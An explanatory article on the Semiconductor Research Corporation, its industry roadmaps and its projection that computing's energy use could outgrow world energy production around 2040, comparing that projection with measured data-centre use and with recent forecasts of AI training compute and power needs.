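# The Semiconductor Research Corporation in AI compute forecasting and AI governance

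## The Semiconductor Research Corporation and its roadmaps

The Semiconductor Research Corporation (SRC) is a nonprofit consortium in Durham, North Carolina, through which chip companies and US government agencies fund university research. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the US chip industry's trade body, founded it in 1982. SRC also publishes planning documents for the industry. One of these, the Decadal Plan for Semiconductors, contains SRC's best-known projection, that computing could need more energy than the world produces by about 2040.

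SRC is not an AI safety organisation. Its work bears on AI because AI runs on the chips that its members design and make. *Compute* is the processing work available to an AI system, or used by it, usually counted in arithmetic operations. Training a large model takes an enormous number of operations, and each one costs energy. That cost, the *energy per operation*, limits how much computing a given power supply can support:

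operations per second = power ÷ energy per operation

In round numbers, a data centre with a 100-megawatt connection and chips that use one picojoule (10⁻¹² joules) per operation can perform at most 10²⁰ operations a second. The operator can double that limit by finding another 100 megawatts or by buying chips that use half a picojoule per operation. Anyone who forecasts the size of future AI training runs therefore needs a view on how fast chips will improve, as well as on money, factories and power stations.

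Regulators have a similar problem. *Compute governance* means regulating AI through computing hardware, such as with export controls on chips, requirements to report training runs above a certain number of operations, and checks on data centres. These rules often contain a number, and its effect changes as chips improve. If a law sets its threshold at a fixed number of operations and the cost of an operation then halves, developers can reach the threshold with half the budget.

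### Members and money

In SIA and SRC's *Decadal Plan for Semiconductors* (2020), a set of webinar slides with the same title as the plan, SRC's chief executive, Todd Younkin, outlined how the consortium works. Companies and agencies pool their money and say what they want investigated, and SRC distributes the money among professors and research centres. The members get back technology, rights to intellectual property, and students to hire. By Younkin's count, SRC had by then put more than $2.2 billion into over 2,000 projects and sponsored more than 14,000 students. Most start-ups do not join. SIA and SRC's *Questions and Answers from SIA/SRC Webinar on the Decadal Plan for Semiconductors* (2020) explains that small firms usually want to receive research money, while SRC's members provide it.

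The trade journalist Mark LaPedus lists AMD, IBM, Intel, Micron, Samsung, SK Hynix, TSMC and Texas Instruments among the current members, with the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation as partners. He does not name Nvidia, the dominant supplier of AI chips, but his list ends with "and others".

No public figure for SRC's whole budget has turned up, but its affiliate SRCCO, which funds large university research centres, offers the group's consolidated accounts on request. According to Siviq's *Srcco*, a web copy of SRCCO's 2024 tax return, the affiliate took in $53.5 million, including $27.5 million in government grants. It paid out $47.1 million, nearly all of it to six universities, with Georgia Tech receiving the most at $11.9 million. The centres are part of JUMP 2.0, a programme that continues a 25-year partnership between DARPA, SRC and industry, according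 to the agency's *JUMP 2.0*.

Other programmes are smaller. SPARC, which SRC launched in 2026 for research on chips and their packaging, began with 21 projects and a little over $13 million, LaPedus reports. Purdue University's *Purdue leads a team of five universities to receive $4.05 million* (2026) describes a team grant of the usual size, with five projects sharing $4.05 million over three years.

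### From research goals to an international roadmap

SRC's planning documents go back almost to its founding. SRC and SIA's October 2020 *Interim Report for the Decadal Plan for Semiconductors* traces a line from SRC's ten-year research goals of 1984 to the National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors of 1994, which became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS) in 1999.

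A semiconductor roadmap is an industry document that sets research targets and dates. The ITRS looked 15 years ahead and dealt mainly with shrinking the features on a chip. Shrinking had sustained Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. ITRS's *System Integration* (2015) recounts that the editions up to 2013 tracked quantities including transistor density, power and the number of processor cores.

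Such numbers were published to coordinate the industry. Refai-Ahmed, Zhirnov and colleagues (2025) credit the ITRS with keeping the industry's development efforts efficient and aligned. This makes it harder to use the roadmap's record as evidence about forecasting. If equipment makers, materials suppliers and chip designers all prepare for the same date, the roadmap helps bring about the progress it describes, so its accuracy comes partly from coordination and partly from foresight.

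SIA stopped taking part after the 2013 edition. Refai-Ahmed and colleagues date the end of the ITRS to 2015 and describe years of disjointed effort afterwards, while *JUMP 2.0 Overview* (Younkin, 2023) dates it to July 2016. The old method was already in trouble by then, because transistor shrinking was approaching physical limits and phones and data centres had requirements that a list of transistor dimensions could not capture.

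### The Decadal Plan

SRC and SIA began work on a successor in 2019. An executive committee met weekly by teleconference. Five workshops, supported by the US Department of Energy, brought in experts from universities, government and industry to discuss computing, analog electronics, communication, security, and memory and storage. Participants tried to quantify each problem, set targets and suggest where research should start. The interim report came out in October 2020 and the full plan in January 2021.

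The interim report lists about 45 committee members. Four worked at national laboratories and a handful at SRC or SIA. Almost all the others came from companies, including Intel, Samsung, TSMC, IBM, AMD, Micron, Qualcomm and Amazon. The list includes no one from Nvidia or from any university, although universities would do much of the research.

The committee organised the plan around five "seismic shifts", and put a yearly sum of new federal money against each:

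1. **Sensing:** sensors will soon produce far more data than anyone can use, so analog hardware must learn to pick out the useful part ($600 million).
2. **Memory and storage:** demand for storage is growing faster than the supply of silicon to build it from ($750 million).
3. **Communication:** the world generates data faster than its networks can carry it ($700 million).
4. **Security:** highly connected systems and AI face threats that call for new hardware ($600 million).
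5. **Energy:** the energy used by computing is rising much faster than the world's energy production, so computing needs far more efficient designs ($750 million).

The total is $3.4 billion a year throughout the decade, on top of existing spending. SRC and SIA describe this as a tripling of federal funding for semiconductor research. It is about seventy times what SRCCO paid out in 2024. The committee divided the money according to market-share trends and its own analysis of research needs.

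The committee said the plan covers "the what, not the how". This was partly because, as SIA and SRC told their webinar audience, nobody could yet identify a path for the five shifts. The ITRS could specify a method because everyone knew that the way forward was to make features smaller. SIA and SRC compared the plan to John F. Kennedy's promise to put a man on the moon, which set a goal, a deadline and a measure of success and left the engineering to others. When asked when new ways of computing would arrive, they said some would come early in the decade and others perhaps after 2030. A date in the Decadal Plan is therefore weak evidence about when a technology will exist.

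### The MAPT Roadmap

The Microelectronics and Advanced Packaging Technologies (MAPT) Roadmap came after the Decadal Plan. Advanced packaging joins several chips closely together, often in stacks, so that they work almost as one. It offers a way to keep improving performance when shrinking transistors alone no longer does. In a talk, SRC's chief scientist, Victor Zhirnov, said that the Decadal Plan defines what the industry needs, MAPT defines how to accomplish it, and federal money under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 pays for carrying it out, a step he called the "implementation plan" (Zhirnov, 2023).

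The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, paid for the planning with a $300,000 grant for 18 months of work. It made the award in April 2022, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *SRC publishes microelectronics and advanced packaging roadmap*. In its announcement, SRC named AMD, IBM, Intel, Texas Instruments, Purdue, SUNY Binghamton and Georgia Tech as key partners in governing the project.

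Universities played a much larger part in this roadmap than on the Decadal Plan's committee. SRC (2023) told a packaging symposium that 102 organisations had joined by February 2023: 34 universities, 22 SRC members, 31 other companies, 7 government bodies, and 8 trade organisations or professional societies. They divided into working groups by subject. The first edition appeared in October 2023, with 298 contributors from 112 organisations. eeNews Europe's *Sustainability key to semiconductor roadmap for the chiplet era* lists the edition's eleven chapters, which range from materials and digital processing to energy efficiency, security and worker training.

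SRC released a second edition of the roadmap in October 2025, again with NIST funding. By SRC's count, more than 370 experts from 132 organisations contributed. The edition added a chapter on digital twins, computer models that mirror a physical product or process. It still takes its goals from the five shifts of 2020, which predate the boom in generative AI. SRC and SIA had planned to refresh the Decadal Plan every two or three years, but in 2025 SRC revised the roadmap for reaching the goals rather than the goals themselves.

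SRC also uses the roadmap to guide research funding. Semiconductor Digest (2024) reported that when SRC offered $13.8 million for university research in 2024, it told applicants that three-year projects should align with MAPT. The sum is small compared with the industry's own research spending, but it gives the roadmap some influence over what academic chip researchers work on.

### Targets, projections and forecasts

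SRC's documents mix three sorts of statement about the future, and much confusion comes from reading one as another.

SRC and SIA's goal for the energy shift is to discover a way of computing that is more than a million times as energy-efficient. They give no probability of success, and a forecaster who used that figure in a model of future AI compute would be treating a goal as an observed trend.

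The plan's argument about storage is a conditional projection, meaning that it states what would follow if certain trends continued. SRC and SIA estimate that by 2040 the world will store between 10²⁴ and 10²⁸ bits, a ten-thousandfold range. Assuming that the industry keeps using silicon flash memory, at about one picogram of silicon per bit, they calculate that 10²⁶ bits would need some 10¹⁰ kilograms of wafers, more than the world's available supply. (A picogram per bit actually gives 10¹¹ kilograms, so one of the interim report's figures is off by a factor of ten.) The calculation is a reason to look for other kinds of storage, which could prevent the shortage. Yet the text then drops the condition and says that the gap between demand and supply "guarantees" prohibitively expensive silicon memory within two decades. The projection about energy in 2040 is also conditional, and just as easy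 to quote without its condition.

SRC and SIA cite forecasts of about 45 trillion sensors in 2032, producing more than a million zettabytes of data a year (a zettabyte is 10²¹ bytes). These are claims about what will happen, so a rough count in 2032 could show whether they were right. The million-fold target cannot be judged right or wrong in this way, and the storage projection could be tested only if its assumptions held.

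SRC has not always distinguished roadmaps from forecasts. One of Younkin's slides in 2020 was titled "Roadmapping: Forecast for Technology Requirements". To an engineer, the phrase means an estimate of what future products will need, but an outsider could easily take it for an estimate of what those products will do.

### Interests and expertise

The Decadal Plan was written by people with a stake in its conclusions. It describes a set of looming crises and asks Congress for $3.4 billion a year to address them, much of which would fund research that the writers' employers use. SIA exists in part to press for such policies, and SRC, whose affiliate gets about half its revenue from government grants, was a likely recipient. The interim report makes the request openly, beginning with an appeal for federal investment signed by both chief executives.

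The same people know things that few others do, including things learned only by trying to manufacture memory. Ian Young of Intel, a member of the committee, had co-written one of the comparisons of experimental devices that SIA and SRC recommended to their webinar audience. When an inventor at the webinar complained that the industry was too conservative about new kinds of memory, the reply was that many designs look reasonably good on paper as single devices, but their cells vary too much to work in very large arrays, and the variation generally gets worse as the cells shrink.

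The plan is more trustworthy on hardware than on demand. The committee has first-hand knowledge of the energy a transistor uses when it switches and the density flash memory can reach, and other engineers can check its numbers. But the plan's projections also depend on how much computing and storage the world will want in twenty years. Chip engineers have no special insight into that, and a high estimate helps the case for funding.

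## The projection that computing will outgrow the energy supply

The Decadal Plan's energy projection starts with single processors and ends with the energy supply of the whole world. SRC and SIA get from one to the other in four steps:

1. The world's demand for computation grows exponentially. The evidence is a 2011 paper in *Science* by Martin Hilbert and Priscila López, who estimated how much information the world could store, communicate and compute. The plan extends their trend to 2050.
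2. As processors get faster, they need more switching for each instruction they carry out.
3. Each switching costs energy, and that cost is falling too slowly to make up the difference.
4. The energy used by general-purpose computing therefore doubles about every three years, while world energy production grows by about 2% a year.

If both trends continue, computing's energy demand will eventually exceed energy production. Zhirnov (2021) put the date at 2040 in *New compute trajectories for energy efficiency*.

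### The compute trajectory

The second step rests on a curve that SRC researchers fitted to real chips. Zhirnov, Cavin and Gammaitoni, in *Minimum Energy of Computing, Fundamental Considerations*, a book chapter of 2014, compared 39 processors that ten companies made between 1971 and 2011. For each chip they multiplied the number of transistors by the clock frequency. The product, β, is the largest number of bit transitions (single switchings of a binary element) that the chip could make in a second. They plotted it against μ, the instructions per second that the chip achieved on standard benchmarks, and the points fell close to a curve:

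μ = kβ^p, with k ≈ 0.1 and p ≈ 0.64

SRC calls this relationship the compute trajectory and usually rounds the exponent p to ⅔. At p = 0.64, a processor needs about three times as many transitions to double its instructions, whereas it would need twice as many if p were 1.

Two chips from the chapter show the effect. Intel's Pentium of 1994 had 3.1 million transistors and ran at 100 megahertz, which works out at about 1.6 million possible transitions per instruction. For Intel's Core i7 2600K of 2011, the figure was about 31 million. Energy per transition fell roughly 1,300-fold over the same period, but energy per instruction fell only about 70-fold because the number of possible transitions per instruction had grown.

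A chip's power is the number of transitions per second (β) multiplied by the energy per transition. SRC can therefore save energy by reducing the energy per transition or by executing more instructions with the same number of transitions.

### Three scenarios

The plan describes three possible futures. In the first, devices keep improving on the present trajectory, and computing's energy use climbs towards the world's total energy production. In the second, which the plan labels "market dynamics limited", energy becomes a constraint before that happens, so the world stops adding computing capacity. In the third, researchers find a way of computing that needs far fewer transitions, and capacity can keep growing.

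SRC and SIA say that the market will limit growth if nothing else does. They are therefore warning that progress in computing could stall, not predicting that computing will consume all the world's energy. Celia Merzbacher, then an SRC vice president, called an earlier version of the chart "obviously a back-of-the-envelope extrapolation that is meant to make a point" in Semiconductor Engineering's *Running Out Of Energy?* (2016).

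### The Landauer limit

Thermodynamics sets a minimum for the energy used in ordinary computing. Erasing one bit of information must release at least k_B·T·ln 2 of heat, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. This minimum, called the Landauer limit, is about 3×10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Erasing information lowers the computer's entropy, so the heat released must raise the entropy of the surroundings by at least as much.

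Ordinary processors erase information all the time. Zhirnov and colleagues give the example of a NAND gate, a basic building block of logic circuits, which takes in two bits and puts out one. Three of its four possible inputs produce the same output, so that output isn't enough to work out the input. A NOT gate only flips a bit, so it loses no information and the limit does not apply to it.

SRC's documents differ on how far today's chips are above the floor. SIA and SRC's *Rebooting the IT Revolution* (2015) puts current energy use at 10⁻¹⁴ joules per transition. The 2020 interim report gives 10⁻¹⁷. SIA and SRC slides from December 2020 give 10⁻¹⁶, as do Zhirnov's slides from April 2021, although another slide in the April set gives 6×10⁻¹⁸.

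The figures differ partly because the 2015 figure covers a whole system, including memory and connections, while the interim report's covers only the processor chip. The method of counting transitions probably matters too. Dividing the Core i7's 95 watts by its β gives 2.4×10⁻¹⁷ joules. If only a quarter of the transistors switch in each cycle, as Zhirnov and colleagues assume elsewhere in their chapter, the result for the same chip is about 10⁻¹⁶ joules. SRC does not reconcile the figures in its documents.

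Even the higher chip-level figure, 10⁻¹⁶ joules, is too close to the Landauer limit for better switches alone to reach the plan's goal of a millionfold gain. Perfect switches at that limit would use about 35,000 times less energy, or about 3,500 times less if the starting point is 10⁻¹⁷ joules. SRC's own target for devices, 10⁻¹⁸ joules, is still above that limit, so most of the gain would have to come from a better trajectory.

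### The millionfold goal

SRC and SIA say that raising p by only about 30% would improve energy efficiency a million times. The algebra is short. Suppose that k stays fixed and a new kind of processor with exponent p′ delivers the same instructions per second as an old one with exponent p. Then

saving = β^(1 − p/p′)

where β is the old processor's transition rate. If p′ is 1.3 times p, the exponent 1 − p/p′ is about 0.23. The saving therefore depends on how large β is:

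| Transitions per second (β) | Saving from a 30% higher p |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ (top of the range on SRC's processor chart) | about 24,000 times |
| 10²⁶ | 1,000,000 times |

The interim report does not specify which β it assumes. No single processor comes near 10²⁶ transitions a second, but Zhirnov's 2018 total for the whole world, 10³⁵ transitions, averages about 3×10²⁷ a second, which would give a roughly two-million-fold saving. However, the formula describes one processor, and the world's computing is spread over billions of them, so the better figure for a real chip is a 24,000-fold saving, which is still enormous.

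There is also no reason for k to stay fixed. Zhirnov offered the human brain as a sign that "alternative trajectory may exist", with the curve μ = 0.0005β^0.91. Its exponent is over 40% higher than the processors', but its k is 200 times smaller, which cancels some of the benefit. The evidence for this curve is thin. It has two adjustable parameters and runs through two points on the slide, so it was bound to fit. One point is the brain, at an estimated 10¹⁹ transitions and 10¹⁴ instructions a second, based on a 1989 analysis of the brain's control functions and a 1998 extrapolation from its image processing.

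A US Department of Energy (DOE) initiative has the slower goal of doubling the energy efficiency of microelectronics every two years, according to DOE's *EES2 Pledge Signing Ceremony Program* (2025). At that pace, efficiency would improve 32-fold in a decade and a millionfold in 40 years.

### From one processor to the whole world

The step from a chip to the planet is the least documented part of the projection. The fullest account is in an appendix to the 2015 report, which turns the formula around to find the transitions needed for a given amount of computing:

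β = 3×10¹⁰ × (millions of instructions per second)^1.56

The exponent is the same relationship in reverse, since 1 ÷ 0.64 is about 1.56. SIA and SRC then took the world's projected computing capacity for 2040, which is about 5×10²³ million instructions per second. General-purpose computers supply only 5×10¹⁹ of that, or one part in ten thousand. The rest comes from special-purpose chips, which in the report include graphics processors (GPUs), the main chips for AI. No formula existed for special-purpose chips, so SIA and SRC doubled the result to account for them "at least partially". That seems a small allowance for chips that supply 99.99% of the projected capacity.

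The appendix does not give the number of processors that share the work either, and the result depends strongly on that number because the exponent is 1.56. A thousand equal processors make a thousand times as many transitions as one, while a single processor a thousand times as fast would make about 48,000 times as many. If one processor supplied the entire general-purpose total for 2040, the formula would give about 10⁴¹ transitions a second. At 10⁻¹⁴ joules each, they would draw more power than the Sun emits, so SIA and SRC must have divided the total among processors somehow.

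The 2020 interim report gives no derivation for its projection, and its numbers are hard to reconcile. It projects nearly 10⁴⁴ bits in 2050, apparently meaning transitions per year. Zhirnov's slides give 10³⁵ transitions and about 10¹⁸ joules for 2018. If energy use doubles every three years from then, it reaches about 1.6×10²¹ joules in 2050, or 1.6×10⁻²³ joules per transition. That is nearly 200 times below the Landauer limit, so either one of these numbers is wrong or they do not measure the same thing.

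### The projection against measured energy use

The three-year doubling can now be compared with what happened. Zhirnov's 10¹⁸ joules for 2018 is about 280 terawatt-hours (TWh). *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites data-centre figures that the International Energy Agency (IEA) published in 2025.

| Year | SRC's trend, general-purpose computing | IEA, data centres |
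|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 280 TWh | – |
| 2024 | 1,100 TWh | about 415 TWh |
| 2030 | 4,400 TWh | about 945 TWh (projected) |

The two columns cover overlapping but different things. SRC's trend includes the processors in laptops, phones and office machines, which the IEA's data-centre figure leaves out, but the IEA counts everything inside a data centre, including cooling and networks. The University of Glasgow's *Low carbon and sustainable computing*, which relies on the 2015 projection, notes that the projection covers only the energy used by the computing device.

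The table cannot refute SRC's projection outright, but it makes the trend look too steep. For the 2024 figure to be right, processors outside data centres would have had to use at least 700 TWh, well over what all the world's data centres used. The IEA also expects data centres' electricity use to take about five years to double, even with the AI boom.

### When the lines would cross

At the plan's own growth rates, computing's energy use would rise from 10¹⁸ joules to overtake world electricity production in about 2039 and total energy production in about 2048. The 2040 date therefore fits electricity, although SRC's documents refer to the world's energy. The calculation uses world energy production of about 6×10²⁰ joules in 2018 and electricity production of roughly 25,000 TWh, inferred from the 1.5% share that Chen and colleagues give for data centres in 2024.

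Computing's energy use would cross total energy earlier, in about 2037, if each transition used 10⁻¹⁶ joules, the "current" figure on the slides. The starting point would then be 10¹⁹ joules. But computing would have used 11% of the world's electricity in 2018 and 40% in 2024, which is plainly too high.

The 2015 report had already said that computing "will not be sustainable by 2040", but it assumed an energy per transition a thousand times higher than the interim report's. At that older figure, the 10³⁵ transitions that Zhirnov counted for 2018 would have used more energy than the world produced that year. The date stayed at 2040 despite the enormous change in inputs, so it is hard to treat that date as the output of one consistent model.

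A tenfold error in the starting point shifts the crossing date by only about 11 years. The date depends much more on the growth rate. If data centres' electricity use kept growing at the rate the IEA projects to 2030, it would not match world electricity production until about 2060, though that extrapolation is no more trustworthy than SRC's.

### Does the curve describe modern computing?

The most damaging objection to the 2015 version came from Chris Rowen, then a chief technologist at the chip-design company Cadence, in Semiconductor Engineering. He accepted that making one processor faster takes a disproportionate amount of power. But he argued that computing increasingly grows by adding processors, which raises power use roughly in proportion to the work done. Changing the exponent from 1.56 to 1.0 moves the projected crisis decades into the future. Rowen added that GPUs and other specialised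 chips are often ten times as efficient as general-purpose processors, and sometimes a hundred times.

SRC has conceded much of this. At the April 2021 webinar, SIA and SRC answered yes when asked whether p would improve for specialised processors. To run ordinary code faster, a general-purpose processor spends much of its energy deciding which instructions to issue and starting work it may not need. GPU programs are already divided into parts that can run side by side, so the chip avoids much of that energy use. According to one webinar slide, wider use of GPUs shifts energy limits "further off in time". SRC gave no revised date and no exponent for GPUs.

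Rowen's point about the number of processors holds even if every chip stays on SRC's curve.

The theoretical basis for the exponent of about ⅔ "is not clearly understood", according to the interim report, though Zhirnov and colleagues thought in 2014 that the close fit suggested "a possible fundamental law". One hypothesis starts from Rent's rule, an observation that the number of outside connections a block of circuitry needs grows as roughly the ⅔ power of the number of components inside it. A webinar attendee noted that the same exponent appears in chemical engineering when a reaction fills a volume but heat must leave through a surface, an analogy that SIA and SRC called "illustrative". Other hypotheses concern how computers represent data and how they divide work between logic, memory and wiring.

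Because theory does not explain the exponent, both the millionfold goal and the forecast are uncertain. If the exponent reflects geometry, engineers may be unable to raise it much on flat chips, and the goal looks remote. If it reflects the habits of processor designers, the trend could break at any time, and extending it to 2040 has little justification. Zhirnov (2022), in *From Decadal Plan to actionable all-industry Roadmap*, still asked how to raise the exponent from ⅔ to 0.9 or 1. Computing inside memory had seemed promising, but a slide at the 2021 webinar reported no breakthrough in energy efficiency, because moving the data still takes so much energy.

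### The record of earlier forecasts

Forecasts of this kind have often been too high. ITIF (2020), a US technology think tank, cites a Huawei researcher's 2017 warning that internet-connected devices could use up to 20% of the world's electricity by 2025. Data centres, which account for only part of that total, used about 1.5% in 2024.

The interim report compares its curve with eight outside estimates, which give the curve some support for the years around 2020. However, some of the estimates cover only servers, while others cover all of information technology. Two are projections, to 2030 and 2040, one of them by Huawei researchers, and agreement between projections is weak evidence that either is right.

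In another of the eight, a 2020 paper in *Science*, Eric Masanet and colleagues estimated by contrast that data centres' energy use rose by only about 6% between 2010 and 2018, to 205 TWh, while the computing done in them grew more than sixfold. More efficient servers and a move to large, well-run facilities offset nearly all the growth. The IEA's estimate of 415 TWh for 2024 suggests that energy use later grew faster, though the two estimates use different methods. Together they imply that energy use doubled in about six years, half the speed of SRC's trend.

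## What SRC's work adds to forecasts of AI compute

Forecasters of AI compute start from the largest training runs instead of the world's total computing. In a training run, a developer builds a new model by having tens or hundreds of thousands of chips work on it together for several months. The compute that goes into it is

training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of the peak achieved × run length

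Public data on these factors go back several years. A forecaster can extend each trend separately, then check whether anyone could supply the chips, money and electricity.

### From chips to gigawatts

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, collected data on about 500 large AI systems from 2019 to early 2025. The performance of the leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year because they had 1.6 times as many chips each year and each chip was 1.6 times as fast. Their hardware cost grew 1.9-fold a year and their power use doubled annually. Operations per second per watt improved only 1.34-fold a year, so part of each chip's gain in speed came from drawing more electricity.

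xAI's Colossus, the leading system in March 2025, had 200,000 chips, cost about $7 billion and needed 300 megawatts of power. If the trends continue, the leading system in June 2030 will have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts. Pilz and colleagues think the industry can probably supply the chips and the money, given how fast chip production has grown and how much companies have pledged to spend. They are less sure about the power, because 9 gigawatts is the output of about nine nuclear reactors and more than any existing industrial site uses. Developers may have to spread a training run over several locations.

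EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), which the research institute Epoch AI prepared for EPRI, a US nonprofit that studies energy, begins with the models instead of the machines. The compute used to train the largest models has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. To turn that into electricity, the report divides:

growth in power = growth in training compute ÷ (growth in run length × growth in energy efficiency)

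Each year, compute grows 4-fold, runs get 26% longer and hardware gets 40% more efficient, so power grows 4 ÷ (1.26 × 1.4), or about 2.3-fold.

EPRI expects the length of training runs to grow by only 10–20% a year through 2030. Many runs already last about 100 days, and a run longer than 14 or 15 months would be outdone by one that started later on better hardware and finished at the same time. Combining random draws from the range for each factor gives power growth of 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year. The largest run would grow from 100–150 MW in 2025 to 4–16 GW in 2030, although EPRI doubts that developers could reach the upper end.

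The two studies are more consistent than their headline rates suggest. Pilz and colleagues find that the speed of the leading company-owned systems, which train frontier models, grew 2.7-fold a year. EPRI finds that frontier training runs have lengthened by about 50% a year since 2018. Together, these rates imply that training compute grew about 4-fold a year, close to the rate EPRI finds in the models.

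Dean (2025) forecasts AI compute from chip supply in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*. Dean expects the world's stock of AI chips to grow 2.25-fold a year, from the equivalent of 10 million Nvidia H100s (the standard AI chip of 2024) in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. In this forecast, chips improve 1.35-fold a year and their number grows 1.65-fold. The number of chips depends on three manufacturing steps, which are making silicon wafers, advanced packaging, and making high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. Wafers are plentiful, since AI chips took at most 3% of the output of TSMC's N5 and N3 production lines in 2023, but packaging and memory limit production.

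| Forecast | What it measures | Growth in power per year | Power needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilz and colleagues | Largest AI supercomputer | 2.0-fold | 9 GW in 2030 |
| EPRI | Largest training run | 2.2- to 2.9-fold | 4–16 GW in 2030 |
| EPRI | All AI data centres | 1.6- to 1.7-fold | over 100 GW in 2030 |
| Dean | All AI data centres | about 1.9-fold | 62 GW in 2027 |
| SRC's trend | All general-purpose computing | 1.26-fold | about 500 GW in 2030 |

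The last row converts SRC's three-year doubling into the same units. That growth rate looks too high for computing as a whole, but it is far too low for AI, which is growing much faster from a much smaller base.

The agreement among the AI forecasts is weaker evidence than it looks. Epoch AI prepared the EPRI report, and Dean takes the chip trend from Epoch AI's data. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* has four authors, two of whom work only at Epoch AI. A flaw in Epoch AI's records would therefore affect all three forecasts.

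### Bit transitions and arithmetic operations

SRC counts bit transitions across all the world's processors, while the AI forecasters count arithmetic operations in AI clusters. SRC also looks decades ahead, whereas the forecasters rarely look more than five years ahead.

No simple conversion links SRC's bit transitions to the operations used to measure AI chips, and applying SRC's compute trajectory to these chips greatly overestimates their power use. By Dean's figures, an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the chip followed SRC's curve and each operation counted as one instruction, it would need 10²⁵ bit transitions a second. At 10⁻¹⁷ joules each, the figure in the Decadal Plan's interim report, it would draw 100 MW, about as much as an entire frontier training run in early 2025. EPRI gives the chip's rated power as 700 watts. Treating an operation as an instruction is crude,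 because a single GPU instruction can set off many operations, but SRC's curve was fitted to general-purpose processors and doesn't account for this.

An advantage of SRC's unit is that counting bit transitions would separate gains in efficiency from reductions in the work each operation does. Most recent models used 16-bit numbers in training, and developers are moving to 8-bit numbers, which on paper doubles the operations a chip can do per watt. EPRI's higher assumption for efficiency growth, 52% a year instead of 33%, comes entirely from this switch. But an 8-bit operation moves fewer bits, so some of the apparent gain in efficiency is a reduction in the work done. The distinction matters for a forecast because developers can shorten their numbers only a few more times.

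The unit also omits everything outside the processor. EPRI reports that a large cluster needs about 1,500 watts for each 700-watt H100, once the other processors, networking and cooling are included. A count of the chip's own transitions would therefore miss more than half of the cluster's electricity use.

### Efficiency against growth

If energy efficiency doubles every two years, it improves 1.41-fold a year and about 1,000-fold in 20 years. If training compute grows 4- to 5-fold a year over the same period and run length stays fixed, the power needed for the largest run still grows about 2.8- to 3.5-fold a year (4 ÷ 1.41 to 5 ÷ 1.41).

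Starting from 150 MW in 2025, the power needed for the largest training run would reach about 1,300 GW, as much as all US power stations can generate, within seven to nine years. Extending a run from 100 days to 400, roughly the longest that makes sense, cuts the power it needs to a quarter, but a developer can do that only once, and it would delay reaching 1,300 GW by only about a year.

Efficiency would have improved only 12- to 20-fold by then, and chips could improve further. In an appendix on long-term limits, EPRI relies on a 2023 estimate by Ho and colleagues that today's type of processor could become 50 to 1,000 times as efficient, with a median of 200. If efficiency improves by 30% a year, about the pace since 2000, chips would take 15 years to reach the bottom of that range and 20 to reach the median. At 50% a year, they would reach the bottom in ten. So limits on electricity supply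 or on investors' willingness to keep funding it should end the present growth in training compute well before chips reach their physical limits. EPRI expects the 4-fold growth to slow "almost certainly by the 2030s".

Money and grid connections limit the size of a cluster, but governments and companies can raise that limit by building power stations or linking several sites. Once hardware reaches a physical limit on efficiency, clusters can still grow, but every further increase in compute needs a proportional increase in power.

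If engineers delivered tomorrow the millionfold efficiency gain targeted in SRC's Decadal Plan, and training compute kept growing 4-fold a year, the largest training run would again use as much power as it does today in ten years. At 5-fold growth, it would take less than nine years.

Efficiency becomes much more important once power stops growing. Unless it makes better use of each chip, a developer with a fixed 10 GW and a fixed run length can then increase compute only as fast as efficiency improves. Over ten years, efficiency gains of 26% a year would multiply compute by 10, and gains of 41% a year by 32. Growth at the present rate of 4x a year would multiply it by a million. A rough estimate of chip efficiency is therefore good enough for a 2028 forecast, but for 2040 it could be one of the most important numbers in the model. SRC's members know most about that longer period.

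EPRI cautions that the compute, efficiency and run length in its method are not independent. If a breakthrough made chips ten times as efficient, developers who were short of power would probably train larger models instead of using less electricity. Where power is the limit, meeting SRC's energy goal would therefore increase AI compute.

### Who uses SRC's projections

SRC's energy projection has had its greatest influence on research policy. The clearest example is Energy Efficiency Scaling for Two Decades (EES2), the Department of Energy initiative behind the goal of doubling efficiency every two years. The draft *Energy Efficiency Scaling for Two Decades Research and Development Roadmap* (Kaarsberg and Shankar, 2024) uses SRC's forecast to show why the initiative is needed. Its executive summary plots the forecast beside two scenarios in which the efficiency goal changes the outcome.

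The text also credits SRC with finding that global computing's energy use had begun doubling every three years by 2010. This presents a projected trend as historical fact, and it is hard to reconcile with Masanet's much flatter estimate for data centres after 2010.

Conference slides on EES2 from the U.S. Department of Energy (2024) cite SRC for a projection that microelectronics could consume nearly 25% of world energy production. This is milder and easier to defend than the claim that computing will outgrow the energy supply by 2040. At the Decadal Plan's growth rates, computing would reach a quarter of world energy production in about 2042.

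The department's use of the projection is not independent support for it, because SRC signed the EES2 pledge and Kaarsberg and Shankar thank Zhirnov for contributing to the roadmap. They also say the roadmap is not meant as a forecast, and they hope it will inspire engineers to "possibly prove wrong dire predictions" about computing's energy use.

The EES2 goal of a 1,000-fold gain is ambitious, at the top of the range given by Ho and colleagues. The comparison is inexact because Ho and colleagues consider current kinds of processor, while the EES2 roadmap covers 55 technologies, from new materials to software. Kaarsberg and Shankar expect that no single one of these technologies will be enough.

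One academic estimate of how much renewable electricity the computing industry will need uses the range of 10–25% annual growth in energy use from SRC's Decadal Plan. At 25% a year, energy use doubles about every three years.

AI forecasters have relied on sources other than SRC. EPRI's report cites no SRC work. Its efficiency trends come from a study of 47 GPUs, a set of nine widely used AI chips, and Koomey's law, the observation that computers' energy efficiency has doubled at a fairly regular pace since 1950. Pilz and colleagues combine their own survey with Epoch AI's hardware data, and Dean extends an Epoch AI trend. These choices make sense because forecasters need the measured performance of chips that companies can buy, and SRC publishes targets for chips that do not yet exist.

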